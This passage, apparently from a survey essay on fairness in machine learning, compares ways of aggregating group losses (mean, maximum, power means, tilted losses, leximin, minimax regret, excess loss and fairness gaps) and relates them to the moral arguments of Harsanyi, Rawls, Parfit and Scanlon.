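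*DuetMoE* (2026), a paper on medical image analysis, instead gives larger losses more weight within each subgroup. A subgroup's score equals its mean loss when all members lose the same amount, and is higher than the mean when their losses differ. This helps account for the person who loses 50 in a group whose average looks acceptable.

### Blending the mean and the maximum

The simplest compromise is a weighted sum of the mean and the maximum. With a weight of 10% on the maximum, P scores 5.3, Q 2.9, R 9 and S 10. Q scores lowest for any weight between about 2% and 87%.

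Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, shows that this blend is also a form of DRO. In the 10% blend, groups can be reweighted as long as each keeps at least 90% of its ordinary weight. Q's score of 2.9 is therefore its highest possible mean loss if the population changes within those limits. A developer who expects modest changes in who uses a system could choose the blend percentage to match them, without settling any moral question.

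The blend meets only the weak transfer principle. It gives extra weight to the worst-off group and treats everyone else as the mean does, so it can neglect a group that is nearly as badly off.

### Breaking ties with leximin

Leximin, like the maximum, gives priority to the worst off. It compares the largest loss under each option, then the second largest if those are equal, and so on. The ten largest losses are all 10 under both Q and S, but the eleventh is 2 under Q and 10 under S, so Q ranks above S. R still ranks above both.

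Leximin satisfies the strict transfer principle. It also favours reducing the harm to the worse off of two people by a tiny amount, however much harm this adds to the other, provided that the other stays better off. The maximum falls in such an exchange only when the person relieved is the worst off in the whole group.

Measured losses seldom tie exactly, which limits leximin's practical use. If S gave all ten people a loss of 9.99 instead of 10, leximin would rank it above Q because of that hundredth of a unit. No continuous formula reproduces leximin's ranking, so a designer can't simply use leximin as a training loss. A power mean is easier to work with and also ranks Q above the original S at every finite $p$.

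### Training with these statistics

Training on a power mean requires little more than reweighting the groups. Each group's influence is proportional to its size times the $(p-1)$th power of its loss. At $p=2$, the ten people under P would have 27% of the influence, compared with 1% under ERM. If each group's loss is convex in the model's parameters, the power mean is also convex for $p\ge 1$, so standard methods find the model that minimizes it.

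Cousins trained linear classifiers this way to predict whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, using five racial groups and powers from 1 to 32. As the power rose, training losses generally rose for white and Asian people and fell for the other groups. Most of the early improvement was in the Black group, 9.6% of the data. The Native American group had even higher losses but made up only 1% of the data, and it improved sharply only at larger powers. Similarly, the ten people in the four-system table benefit only when $p$ is high.

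Larger powers also increased overfitting, especially in groups with only about 400 people. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) finds that overfitting to a small group can be less severe than the group's sample size suggests, because the other groups' data rule out many of the models that would fit the quirks of the small group's sample.

#### Experiments with tilted losses

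Li and colleagues found that training with a tilted loss took at most two to three times as long as ERM. In one test, they trained a model on data from 23 vehicle sensors without pooling the data. Accuracy on the worst tenth of sensors rose from 42% with standard training to 71% with a tilt of 0.1, while average accuracy stayed at 85%.

Another test used 5,000 small curve-fitting tasks. The table gives the error on new tasks after training on the mean loss, a tilted loss with $t=2$, or the maximum loss.

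| Training objective | Mean error | Worst tenth | Single worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.23 | 5.16 | 19.1 |
| Tilted loss | 1.14 | 4.29 | 13.6 |
| Maximum | 1.25 | 4.85 | 14.3 |

Training on the tilted loss gave better results than training on the maximum, even on the worst task. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of optimising a maximum over so many tasks. An intermediate statistic can therefore be a good training objective even for someone who cares only about the worst off.

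Sometimes a simpler fix does almost as well. On a dataset about HIV, a tilt of 50 raised accuracy on the rarer class from 82% to 92% and lowered overall accuracy from 93.4% to 92.4%. Keeping the ERM model and lowering its threshold for predicting the rarer class also gave 92% accuracy on that class, with 91.7% overall.

#### Newer algorithms

Cousins's 2023 paper covers the case where designers don't know the groups' true sizes. Its method minimises the power mean under the least favourable sizes in a permitted set. For $p\ge 1$ and convex losses, an algorithm can alternate between improving the model and making the sizes less favourable, and standard theory guarantees that suitable versions converge.

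The paper also defines a family of statistics that sort the losses, give the larger ones larger weights and then take a power mean. This family includes both the Gini averages and the unweighted power means, but nobody has yet found a set of axioms that singles it out. Only the mean and the maximum satisfy the axioms for both the Gini averages and the unweighted power means. The paper reports no experiments, so the practical value of the larger family is unknown.

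Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, give a faster method for fitting linear models. Their objective counts groups equally and runs from the average group loss to the worst:

$$\min_x\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(x)^{q/2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups and $L_i$ is a group's mean squared error. At $q=2$ this is the average, so $q$ is twice the power $p$ used above. Most of the computing time goes on solving systems of linear equations. For a fixed $q$, the number of systems grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. For the worst-group objective, the researchers' bound on this number grows faster, roughly quadrupling when the error must be eight times smaller. The researchers suggest that the intermediate objectives may be easier to optimise than the maximum.

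They also advise using the worst-group objective once $q$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of groups, because the two objectives then agree to within a constant factor. This advice is reasonable when computing time is the concern, but a constant factor can still change a decision. In the four-system table, Q's power mean is within a factor of two of its maximum from about $p=6.6$, but Q still ranks ahead of R until $p=44$.

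Manoj and Patel's experiments test only the worst-group end of the range between mean and maximum. One experiment predicts income for 10,200 people in the 50 US states and Puerto Rico. Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), squared error averaged 108 across regions and was highest in California, at 138. Minimising the worst-group loss instead brought every region's error to between about 107 and 114. Manoj and Patel's new method took 0.019 seconds to come within 1% of the optimum, while a standard alternative took 0.066 seconds.

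The regions where ERM had the highest loss were mostly large or rich, such as California and New York. Reducing their errors increased the errors in poorer states that ERM had fitted well. The statistic worked as the researchers intended, but these regions weren't the ones most people would call worst off.

### Choosing the parameter

A designer can choose $p$ by deciding how much extra loss for some people is acceptable to reduce the loss of others. Suppose the designer would accept up to five extra units, spread over people who lose 2, to spare one unit for someone who loses 10. For small changes, that implies $p=2$. A limit of 25 units would imply $p=3$.

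People's answers may not fit a single power. In the survey by Cooper and colleagues, a step down the life-satisfaction scale weighed about four times as much as a step up. If a step is one unit, reproducing that ratio takes a power of about 8 when everyone starts with a loss of 5, but about 3.8 when everyone starts with a loss of 2. For very small steps no power reproduces it, because a power mean gives almost equal weight to a tiny gain and a tiny loss from the same starting point. Rank weights can reproduce it, which is some reason to doubt that power means describe how people judge inequality.

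Tuning the parameter on validation data doesn't remove the problem. If a designer tries several powers and keeps the model with the best worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy becomes the real criterion and the power is just a training setting. Tuning this way can still be sensible. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that the tilted loss is reliable for all values of $t$ at once if every group's measured loss is reliable, so comparing many values on the same data needn't be misleading.

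A designer may not need an exact value. The table shows which parameters favour each of the four systems. S never wins.

| Statistic | P is best | Q is best | R is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean, $p$ | 1 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 44 | above 44 |
| Tilted loss, $t$ | below 0.044 | 0.044 to 4.6 | above 4.6 |
| Blend, weight on the maximum | below 2% | 2% to 87% | above 87% |

People who disagree about whether $p$ should be 2 or 20 can therefore agree on Q. Q is also a safe choice for someone with no view about $p$, since its power mean is never more than 41% above the best available. P's can be more than four times the best, and R's six times.

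The choice of $p$ may matter more in real decisions. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, which deals with benefits and powers up to 1, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note that a small change in $p$ can sometimes lead to a very different policy. They propose giving decision-makers a short list that includes a nearly optimal policy for every $p$. Their algorithm starts with the best policy for a very low $p$, raises $p$ until that policy might fall below a chosen fraction of the optimum, and then adds the best policy for the new value. The list can be short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards.

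In one example, a health programme had to decide which people to contact on a limited budget. Three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60% of the best achievable score at every $p$, and they favoured different age and education groups. Staff could then compare the policies' effects on those groups instead of debating which $p$ to use. But 60% is a loose guarantee, and a stricter one would generally need more policies.

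The list also depends on which family of statistics it has to cover. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) shows that a list covering every sum of the largest few losses (CVaR in another form) may not cover every power mean.

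## Moral arguments for the mean, the maximum and the compromises

Mathematics can show which degree of inequality aversion favours which system, but not which degree is right. Philosophers and economists have argued about that for decades, mostly with whole societies in mind. They usually measure well-being instead of loss, so the worst-off person is the one with the lowest number.

### Harsanyi's theorem

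The best-known argument for the mean starts from how people should judge risks. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, relied on premises that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate roughly as follows:

1. What is good for each person under risk follows expected utility theory. The value of a risky prospect is the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, added up.
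2. The overall moral judgement of risky prospects follows the same theory.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

Suppose a coin toss affects Ann and Bob under one of three plans.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both lose 10 | Neither loses anything |
| Coin decides | Only Ann loses 10 | Only Bob loses 10 |
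| Ann for certain | Only Ann loses 10 | Only Ann loses 10 |

Under the first two plans, Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of losing 10. Each plan is equally good for both of them, so by the third premise the plans are equally good overall. By the second premise, a plan's overall harm $H$ is the average of the harm in its two outcomes:

$$\tfrac12 H(\text{both})+\tfrac12 H(\text{neither})=\tfrac12 H(\text{Ann})+\tfrac12 H(\text{Bob})$$

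If we count the harm as zero when nobody loses anything, then $H(\text{both})=H(\text{Ann})+H(\text{Bob})$. When a choice affects only Ann, the third premise makes the overall judgement follow her utilities. The same reasoning extends to other losses and more people, and yields a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the weights equal by also assuming that it doesn't matter which person has which level of well-being.

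The maximum conflicts with the third premise. It is always 10 when the coin decides who loses, but it averages 5 under the shared fate. Someone who averages the maximum over the possible outcomes must therefore prefer the shared fate, though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to.

#### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up utilities, which need not measure well-being. The utilities come from judgements about risk, so they may partly reflect caution. Suppose the badness of a loss for each person is the square of its size. Each person would then rather lose 7 for certain than face a 50% chance of losing 10, because 49 is less than 50. Under the theorem, we would add up the squared losses, which gives the same ranking as the power mean with $p=2$ and favours Q over P.

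Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem still matters because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Neutrality about risks to well-being leads to the mean, while caution leads to extra weight for the badly off. They tentatively suggest neutrality, because if everyone's utilities must follow the same scale, everyone must share one attitude to risk, and neutrality is the least arbitrary candidate. But neutrality implies that a decent life for certain is no better than an even chance of doubling its well-being or losing it all.

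Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the dispute is largely about words. On this view, nobody before decision theory had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, and judgements about risk are a reasonable way to settle it. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, agree with Sen that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, but hold that it could follow if further axioms were added.

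Even if Greaves is right, the theorem supports averaging only on that scale. The losses that engineers average, such as error rates, seldom come from anyone's judgements about risk, so the theorem can't show that these losses are the right numbers to add up.

#### Diamond's objection

Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected to the second premise. If Ann and Bob matter equally, it is equally bad for either of them to lose 10. The premise then implies that letting the coin decide who loses is no better than choosing Ann for certain, even though the coin gives her a chance of avoiding the loss.

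One reply is to count the denial of a fair chance as part of Ann's harm. She then loses more than 10 when the planner picks her without a toss, so the premise no longer implies that the plans are equal. This reply preserves the theorem but requires a way to measure unfairness. Another reply is that once the coin has landed on heads, Ann is as badly off as if the planner had picked her. A planner who valued the toss would then seem to have the same reason to toss again.

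Rejecting expected utility theory may not be enough to avoid the sum. Cibinel notes that the third premise also leads to a sum when combined with a weaker principle, statewise dominance. Under this principle, one plan is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case. Diamond has to reject statewise dominance too, because the coin leaves exactly one person with a loss of 10 whichever way it lands. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) also reaches a sum without assuming expected utility theory for individuals or society.

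People who value equality for its own sake may reject the third premise instead. They can prefer the shared fate because it never leaves Ann and Bob unequal, even though each faces the same risk under the coin flip.

The theorem also requires people to agree about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, no overall judgement can satisfy all the premises.

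### An equal chance of being anyone

In his other argument, from *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a person choosing between social systems. This person has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, with that individual's tastes. If they maximise expected utility, they will choose the system with the highest average utility.

In the four-system table, the chooser's expected loss equals the mean loss, so a risk-neutral chooser would pick P. One who cared about squared losses would pick Q. Sen's objection therefore applies here too, and Mongin and Pivato point out that people with different attitudes to risk will reach different rankings. They also doubt that someone can set aside all their own preferences and still be the person making the judgement.

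When Frohlich and Oppenheimer put students behind a partial veil of ignorance, only one group in 34 chose the plain average. The result shows how those students felt about risk and fairness, but it can't settle what a rational chooser would do.

### Rawls's difference principle

The philosopher John Rawls used the same device to reach a different conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts from the conviction that larger advantages for many people can't justify sacrifices by a few. He imagines people agreeing on principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or aims in life. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then adopt the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if these are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

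Rawls's difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. It compares the long-run prospects of social classes, such as unskilled workers, for income, wealth and other goods that are useful whatever a person's aims. Rawls didn't intend it as a rule for ranking every decision by its effect on the unluckiest person.

Rawls also denied that people behind the veil should assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. They have no evidence about the chances, and their choice will shape their own lives and those of their descendants, to whom they must be able to justify it. He thought preparing for the worst was reasonable when the chances are unknown, gains above a secure minimum matter little, and the alternatives could have intolerable results.

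Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you are offered either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first bet, you are acting as though the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning. Similarly, people who choose a society by its worst position are acting as though they are almost certain to end up in that position.

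This is a strong reply if the choice behind the veil is a gamble by self-interested people. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes his standard of fairness from the rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the standard that don't depend on the rule. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals, autonomy and reciprocity in Rawls's case and impersonal concern for everyone in Harsanyi's. Harsanyi allowed that equal chances could simply express the principle that everyone's interests have equal weight. On that reading, each man built part of his conclusion into his description of the choice.

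#### What carries over to worst-group loss

Rawls's principle resembles worst-group loss because both evaluate an arrangement by how a typical member of the worst-placed group fares. But his groups differ in their prospects over a whole life, in a society that nobody chose to be born into. The group with the highest loss from one piece of software may be well off in other ways, like the people in the richer states in the income-prediction experiment.

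A designer may also know that the groups contain 900, 90 and 10 people, and so know the chance of belonging to each. The designer could ignore these chances on moral grounds, as Rawls did, but would then have to defend those grounds.

Rawls's other conditions can support Q over P more easily than R over Q. Suppose a loss of 40 ruins someone's life, while a loss of 10 is bearable. Moving from P to Q then spares ten people an intolerable outcome. Moving from Q to R only makes a bearable loss slightly smaller, and Rawls gives no reason to think that the resulting loss to everyone else matters little.

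The argument carries over best when a system works like an institution, for example by deciding who receives welfare benefits across a country. People can't easily avoid such a system, and it may affect their prospects for years.

### Harsanyi's cases against the maximum

Harsanyi thought the difference principle was unacceptable as a basic rule of morality. In one of his cases, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argued that, under the principle, the doctor would have to give the drug to the cancer patient because that patient is less fortunate.

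This case is less decisive than it looks. Whoever goes without the drug dies soon, so if we compare how long each patient has left, the worst outcome is about the same either way. Leximin would then break the tie in favour of the patient who could recover.

Another case avoids this problem. A very expensive treatment would slightly help one person with a severe mental disability, but paying for it would deprive some gifted people of higher education. The disabled person is worst off either way, so the principle requires the treatment, no matter how many people go without higher education or how much they want it.

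According to Harsanyi, Rawls answered that the principle was for large-scale questions, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi found this baffling, because a country also has to decide whether scarce medical care should go to those who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that choice may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asked what number of people could possibly mark the point where one moral principle gives way to another.

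The question about numbers is only partly relevant, because Rawls limited his principle by the kind of decision, not the number of people. The example of national health policy is harder for him to answer. He could reply that the difference principle covers income and wealth, and that he assumed everyone was healthy enough to take part in society. But the more narrowly the principle applies, the less it supports minimising the maximum harm in other areas.

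The maximum also does not depend on how many people are badly off. If 1,000 people each lose 10 and a new policy spares all but one of them completely, the maximum is still 10. The new policy is better under leximin. But under both rules, a loss of 9.9 for everyone is better than a loss of 10 for that one person, even though it would raise the total loss from 10 to 9,900.

Harsanyi still thought the maximum was a useful approximation in studies of income tax. It needs fewer comparisons of well-being between people than the average does, and he expected the two to agree in most everyday cases.

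### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is a compromise between these positions. Parfit (1997) defines it in *Equality and Priority* as the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a small benefit to someone worse off.

Parfit takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy child and one disabled child can move to a city, where the children's well-being would be 20 and 10, or to a suburb, where it would be 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30. Someone who chooses the city must give more weight to the disabled child's gain of one unit than to the healthy child's loss of five.

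The weight depends on a person's own level, not on how they compare with others. Parfit says that people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, helping the disabled child would be just as urgent if the child had no healthier sibling. People who value equality, by contrast, care about the comparison itself.

Parfit also imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. A prioritarian can prefer the equal world without objecting to inequality as such, but the choice depends on how much priority the worse off get. If we add up the square roots of people's well-being, the unequal world is as good as one with everyone at 145.7, so it is slightly better than the equal world. If we add up logarithms instead, it is only as good as one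 with everyone at 141.4, so the equal world is better. Parfit doesn't choose a formula, and he thinks the right amount of priority may not be precise.

#### The levelling-down objection

Suppose a disaster makes everyone as badly off as the worst-off person and helps nobody. If inequality is bad in itself, the disaster has made the world better in one way. Blinding everyone who can see would also make the world better in one way, because it would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people.

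In the four-system table, moving from Q to S is a change of this kind, because it hurts 990 people and helps nobody. Someone who cared only about the gap between groups would welcome it, but a prioritarian would see nothing good in it.

Most egalitarians can oppose levelling down overall, because they also care about how well off people are. This doesn't answer the objection, which is that levelling down isn't good *in any way*. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, and argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted. Parfit thought the objection had great force but wasn't decisive.

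Other egalitarians avoid the objection by holding that unequal treatment is unjust, but not that unequal outcomes are bad in themselves. They can object to someone unfairly receiving less, but not to an inequality that nobody caused or could prevent.

#### Priority under risk

One difficulty for prioritarianism is that it can favour a choice that gives everyone affected a smaller expected gain. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) discusses two strangers, Tom and Ted. One has a well-being level of 10 and the other 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse off. We can raise the worse-off man from 10 to 20 or the better-off man from 80 to 91. The second choice gives each man an expected gain of 5.5, compared with 5 for the first, but a prioritarian may still choose the first.

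This conflicts with Harsanyi's third premise if expected well-being measures what is good for each man. Parfit accepts the conflict. We know that the second choice would in fact fail whichever man is badly off, even though we can't say who he is.

He takes the same view when Tom and Ted are certain to be equally well off, either both at 10 or both at 80, so the choice can't favour one over the other. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve make this kind of objection with the case of a single person who faces a risk. If nobody else is involved, they see no reason to prefer a smaller expected benefit just because it would come when the person was worse off. In their view, extra concern for the worse off makes most sense when different people have competing claims.

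### Comparing claims person by person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a technician who is in severe pain after an accident in a television station. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a football match that a very large audience is watching. If we add up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience could justify leaving him there. Scanlon thinks we should instead compare the technician's claim with each viewer's separately, in which case his claim is stronger however many people are watching.

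This differs from minimising the maximum because a person's claim depends on how much they stand to lose from the choice, not only on how badly off they end up. The table applies the simplest version to three of the four systems.

| Choice | Largest claim for the first | Largest claim for the second | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 1 unit, for each of 900 people | 30 units, for each of ten people | Q |
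| Q or R | 7 units, for each of 990 people | 1 unit, for each of ten people | Q |
| P or R | 8 units, for each of 900 people | 31 units, for each of ten people | R |

Q beats both alternatives, and the designer doesn't have to choose a power or a fraction. In versions that also strengthen the claims of people who are worse off, Q still wins unless a unit for someone losing about 10 counts more than seven times as much as a unit for someone losing between 2 and 9.

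#### Large numbers

If we can save either one person's life or five other people's lives, each person has an equally strong claim. If we only compare one person's claim with another's, we have no reason to save the five, which most people find hard to accept. Voorhoeve proposes adding up claims, but only those strong enough compared with the strongest claim at stake. Under this rule, five lives outweigh one, but no number of headaches outweighs a life.

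This leaves the problem of deciding which lesser harms can outweigh a worse one when enough people suffer them. A large number of people losing a leg might outweigh one death, and an even larger number losing a finger might outweigh the lost legs. After enough steps like these we reach headaches, even though headaches can't outweigh a death directly.

Comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle. Suppose three people lose 0, 1 and 3 under option A, 3, 0 and 1 under B, and 1, 3 and 0 under C. Judging each pair by the largest claim ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. No statistic that gives each option a single score can reproduce this ranking, so a designer can't simply turn this view into a training loss.

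#### Risk

Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a million people a week of mild illness but give each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Before anyone receives it, everyone might reasonably want it. Afterwards, we should expect about one death, and the person who dies has a far stronger claim than anyone who avoided a week of illness.

If we compare claims by how things turn out, we may have to forbid the vaccine, along with many ordinary activities such as air travel. We can allow the vaccine if we compare claims by people's prospects beforehand, but then we might accept one death when nobody knows who will die and reject the same death when we know who it will be.

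The choice between P and Q has the same structure. If nobody knows who the ten people will be, everyone's expected loss is lower under P, so a risk-neutral person would have a claim in favour of P. Once we know who the ten are, each of them has a claim of 30 units in favour of Q.

### A group's average and a person's fate

Few of these arguments concern group averages. Harsanyi adds up individual utilities, Parfit looks at each person's level of well-being and Scanlon compares individual claims. Rawls does consider typical members of social classes, but he is judging institutions that shape the prospects of a whole class.

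Protecting the worst-off group may leave the worst-off person unprotected. Suppose everyone in a group of 100 loses 5. In a second group of 100, one person loses 201 and the other 99 lose 1 each, for an average of 3. A new system lowers everyone's loss in the first group to 4 but raises the worst-off person's loss to 251. The second group's average rises only to 3.5, so worst-group loss falls from 5 to 4 even though the worst-off person loses 50 more.

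There can still be good reasons to track groups. If a system makes more errors for people with a particular accent or skin colour, the pattern may be evidence of unfair treatment, which matters even when the people affected aren't the worst off. Group averages are also less sensitive to a single faulty record. But anyone concerned with the worst-off person also needs to look at the largest individual losses in every group, including groups with a low average loss.

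## What is compared across groups: raw loss, excess loss, gaps and sampling error

An aggregation statistic takes a number for each group, which so far has usually been the group's average loss. A designer could instead use how far that loss is above the lowest loss any model could reach, or compare the groups' losses with each other, and either change can reverse a decision.

Suppose no available model can bring group A's loss below 5, while group B's can fall to 1. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss any available model can achieve for that group.

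| Model | Loss, A | Loss, B | Worst loss | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| U | 5.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Minimising worst-group loss selects T, although compared with U it lowers A's loss by only 0.1 units and raises B's by 3.8. Minimising worst excess loss selects U. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* that one group with very noisy data can dominate the maximum raw loss, so that the other groups have almost no influence on training.

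### Minimax regret

Choosing the model with the lowest worst excess loss is called minimax regret:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \big\{L_g(\theta)-L_g^{*}\big\}$$

Here $L_g^{*}$ is the lowest loss that any available model gives group $g$. Subtracting it would make no difference to ERM, just as Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment would make none. If every $L_g^{*}$ is zero, minimax regret is the same as group DRO.

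In the four-system table, the lowest available losses for the three groups are 1, 2 and 9. The worst excess loss is 31 under P, 1 under Q, 8 under R and 9 under S. Minimax regret therefore selects Q, as Scanlon's comparison of claims did, because both methods are based on how much people stand to lose from a choice.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of how noise leads group DRO to the wrong choice. In one group, everyone's true value is 0.1. In the other, each person's value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict the same value for everyone, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

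| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The noisy group would have a loss of 0.25 even with its ideal prediction of 0.5. Group DRO still gives a prediction of 0.6, which lowers that group's loss by 0.03 and raises the steady group's by 0.21.

Minimax regret can also go wrong, as another of their examples shows. The losses below follow that example, using 0.01 for a small difference that the example leaves unspecified.

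| Model | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks model 2, which is 0.01 better than model 3 for the first group and 0.5 worse for the second. Agarwal and Zhang consider model 3, which group DRO picks, arguably the right choice. Model 2 wins only because model 1, which performs terribly for the second group, sets the first group's floor (the lowest loss any listed model achieves) at zero. If we delete model 1, that floor rises to 0.5 and minimax regret switches to model 3. Under minimax regret, a model that nobody would deploy can therefore determine which of the other two wins, whereas removing a model never changes how worst-group loss ranks the others.

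Excess loss has an advantage over raw loss when a model is used somewhere new. Suppose a model learns from several hospitals, and patients at a new hospital follow a blend of the patterns at the old ones. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) proves that the model's excess loss at the new hospital will be no higher than its worst excess loss at the old ones. The same guarantee can fail for raw squared error if some hospitals have noisier measurements than others, because extra noise raises the error of even a perfect model.

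### Estimating the floor

Nobody knows a group's lowest attainable loss in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe a direct way to estimate it:

1. Train a separate model for each group, using only that group's data.
2. Measure each model's loss on new examples from its group, and take this as the floor.
3. Train the shared model to minimise the worst difference between a group's loss and its floor.

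If each step uses 1,000 examples per group, twenty groups need 60,000 examples in all, about three times as many as the last step alone. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that runs the steps side by side, so a designer can stop at any time and have a usable model.

The floor is harder to estimate for small groups, because a separate model trained on few people will be poor and will make the floor look too high. The group then appears to have little excess loss, and training gives it too little weight. Konti and colleagues, who grouped patients by the tests they had taken, guard against this with nested cross-validation. They hold out part of a group's data, use the rest to choose and train a model, and measure its loss on the held-out part. They repeat this until every patient has been held out once. To choose the type of model, they split the training part again, because a model usually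 looks better than it is on the data used to choose it. Finally, they lower the estimated floor by a margin that grows with its uncertainty.

For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the floor from 0.237 to 0.027. Training then treats almost all of that hospital's loss as avoidable, which is close to using raw loss. In a test where the hospitals shared no measurements, the method's worst excess loss was 0.219, higher than the rival methods' 0.178 to 0.201. Konti and colleagues think the unreliable floors are a likely reason. In the same kind of test on a much larger US health survey, their method's worst excess loss was 0.278, lower than its rivals' 0.299 to 0.373.

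Errors in the estimated floors can change the choice of model only if they differ between groups. These differences are likely to be largest when some groups are much smaller than others.

### When the floor is part of the problem

A group's floor can be high because of the data collected, not because of the group itself. Konti and colleagues prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has all the other's tests plus some extra ones, the group with the extra tests has a floor at least as low as the other's. Patients at a poorly equipped clinic may therefore seem harder to diagnose only because the clinic has measured less.

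Suppose group A's floor of 5 would drop to 2 if its clinics ordered one more blood test. Without that test, model U's excess loss for A is only 0.1, so a report based on excess loss would list A as well served. But A's patients would still have a loss of 5.1, and the clinics could prevent about 3 units of it by ordering the test.

Past injustice can raise a floor too. If doctors have often dismissed one group's symptoms, its medical records will contain wrong diagnoses that no model can predict well. Subtracting the floor then treats the results of that neglect as unavoidable. To a prioritarian, A's patients are badly off whatever the reason. A designer who can't lower their loss by training might still collect better data or leave their cases to human specialists.

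So excess loss is useful for choosing between models trained on the same data, as long as the floors are reliable. It's a poor guide to who is worst off or where to spend money on better data, and raw losses matter more for those questions.

### Gaps and levelling down

Many fairness methods compare the groups with each other instead of with a floor. The gap between the worst-off and best-off groups is 39 under P, 8 under Q and zero under both R and S, so minimising it would favour levelling down from Q to S.

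In machine learning, the gap is often in a rate instead of an average loss. Three common requirements are:

- **Statistical parity:** the system gives favourable decisions to the same percentage of each group.
- **Equality of opportunity:** among people who qualify for a favourable decision, the system gives one to the same percentage of each group.
- **Equalised odds:** equality of opportunity holds, and the system also gives favourable decisions to the same percentage of the unqualified people in each group.

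Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field has adopted strict equality as its default goal and that many of its methods reach it by levelling down. One of their main examples is cancer screening. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A developer can close the gap by lowering the tool's sensitivity for the first group to 70%. The tool then misses 200 more cases for every 1,000 people with cancer in that group, and detects no extra cases in the other group. Other examples involve methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two open-source toolkits for reducing such gaps.

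A gap shrinks by the same amount whether the model improves for the worse-off group or gets worse for the better-off group. Improving it for the worse-off group may take new data or better measurements, but a developer can always make it less accurate for the better-off group. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that a model that performs no better than chance for everyone has no gap, so it is perfectly fair by this standard even though it is useless. The paper recommends that researchers report the average and every group's performance alongside any gap or worst-group figure.

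#### Minimum standards instead of equality

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach a set level for every group, such as detecting 80% of cancers. The screening tool would then have to improve for the second group but could go on detecting 90% in the first. This resembles the rule the students favoured in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, which was to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum. Minimum rate constraints differ from minimising worst-group loss because they require no further improvement once every group has reached the set level.

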